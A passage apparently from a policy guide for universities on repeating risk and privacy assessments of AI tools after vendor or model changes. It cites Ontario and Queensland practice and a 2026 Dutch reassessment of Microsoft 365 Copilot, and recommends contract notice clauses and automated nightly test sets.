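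| Another company processes the data | The old contract and privacy assessment no longer cover everything | Review the contract and where the data goes |

Ontario's government considers threat assessments necessary before a system goes into use and again when it changes significantly. Queensland's auditors recommended that the state clarify how often agencies should repeat their assessments and whether they should assess tools already in use, and the state agreed. Neither government has shown how much harm repeat assessments prevent, but old test results don't cover a new version of a system.

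In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Kimmijser (2026) reports that SURF and the Dutch purchasing office reassessed Copilot again in May 2026 and left their advice unchanged. Kimmijser works for Microsoft, which has an interest in the result.

The cost of testing is manageable if the institution saves its test cases and automates most of the scoring. Biometric Update reports that, under federal guidance, agencies that evaluate a product independently should use test data the supplier can't see. Universities should do the same.

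The institution also has to find out when something has changed. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it decides when to replace the model and can finish the tests first. Some cloud services let customers stay on a fixed version for a time. The supplier of a licensed chat product may switch everyone to a new model overnight, so the contract should require advance notice and, if possible, let administrators keep new functions off until they have tested them. A short set of test questions that runs automatically every night would catch some unannounced changes.
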